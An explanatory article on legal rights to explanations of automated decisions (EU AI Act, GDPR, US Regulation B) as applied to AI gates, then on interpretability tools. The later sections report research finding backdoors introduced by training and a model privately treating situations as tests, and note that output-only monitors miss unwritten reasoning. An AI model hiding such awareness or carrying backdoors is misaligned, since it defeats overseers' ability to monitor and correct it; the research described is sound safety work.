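Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The organisation that used the system must provide them. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, if the person considers that these effects harm their health, safety or fundamental rights.

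Most of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act*, updated on October 21, 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III until December 2, 2027. Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from August 2, 2028. Articles 12 and 14 are among the postponed rules. The date for Article 86 is less clear. It is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, which suggests August 2026, but it covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and none of the timeline's milestones mentions it.

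Annex III covers uses such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review notes. Its entry on credit assessment exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. The Act's preamble says that components used only for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure. A gate that blocks dangerous commands is therefore usually not high-risk, even at a power company, but a system that an employer uses to monitor and evaluate its staff's behaviour can be high-risk even if the employer calls it a security tool.

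The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a separate right to an explanation when a company makes a decision about them entirely by automated means and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this right in case C-203/22 on February 27, 2025, after a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough.

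The suggestion resembles the replacement tests researchers use to measure faithfulness. A quoted passage that had no effect on the result would not satisfy the suggestion. If a company argues that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests.

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders who refuse credit to give the specific, principal reasons. Stating that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose a principal reason, such as the commentary's example of a car's age, even if the applicant can't see its connection to creditworthiness. A similar rule for security decisions would require the blocked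 upload's record to mention the hour.

| Automated decision | AI Act's high-risk rules | GDPR right to an explanation | US credit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gate blocks an agent's command | Usually not | Usually not | No |
| A system closes a security alert | Usually not | Usually not | No |
| A bank holds one payment as suspected fraud | Usually not | Only if fully automated and significant for the person | Usually not |
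| A lender refuses a credit application as suspected fraud | Not for a system that only detects fraud | Usually, if fully automated | Yes |
| An employer's monitoring system leads to a dismissal | Yes, if its purpose is to monitor and evaluate staff | Yes, if fully automated | No |

The European credit case and the American rule both require the actual reasons for a decision. A lender that files self-quotations or excerpts chosen by a second model can't be sure it is giving those reasons. For an ordinary gate, the company's need to investigate incidents is a stronger reason to keep a testable record than any of these laws.

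### Influences that are not in the input

Some causes of a verdict come from the model's training and don't appear in any passage that could be quoted. Ablation could show that the gate relied on the hour, but not why it treats night-time sessions as dangerous. Perhaps most of the night-time examples in its training data were attacks. Training may also have made the model too likely to allow commands in general. That tendency would affect every input, so no deletion would identify a responsible sentence.

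Finding such influences requires examining the model itself. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons in models before and after further training. Their method helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the training had introduced, including backdoors, which appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. An operator would need the weights of both versions to do the same, and companies that rent a decision model rarely have either.

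Other tools read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so a description, like an excerpt, can be plausible and wrong. The researchers therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

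Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, sets out Anthropic's view of such tools as of December 3. Monitors that read only a model's output and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Monitors that read internal activity can catch some of what the others miss, but Anthropic doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

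An operator with access to a gate's internals could still use such a monitor to choose which stored verdicts to test.
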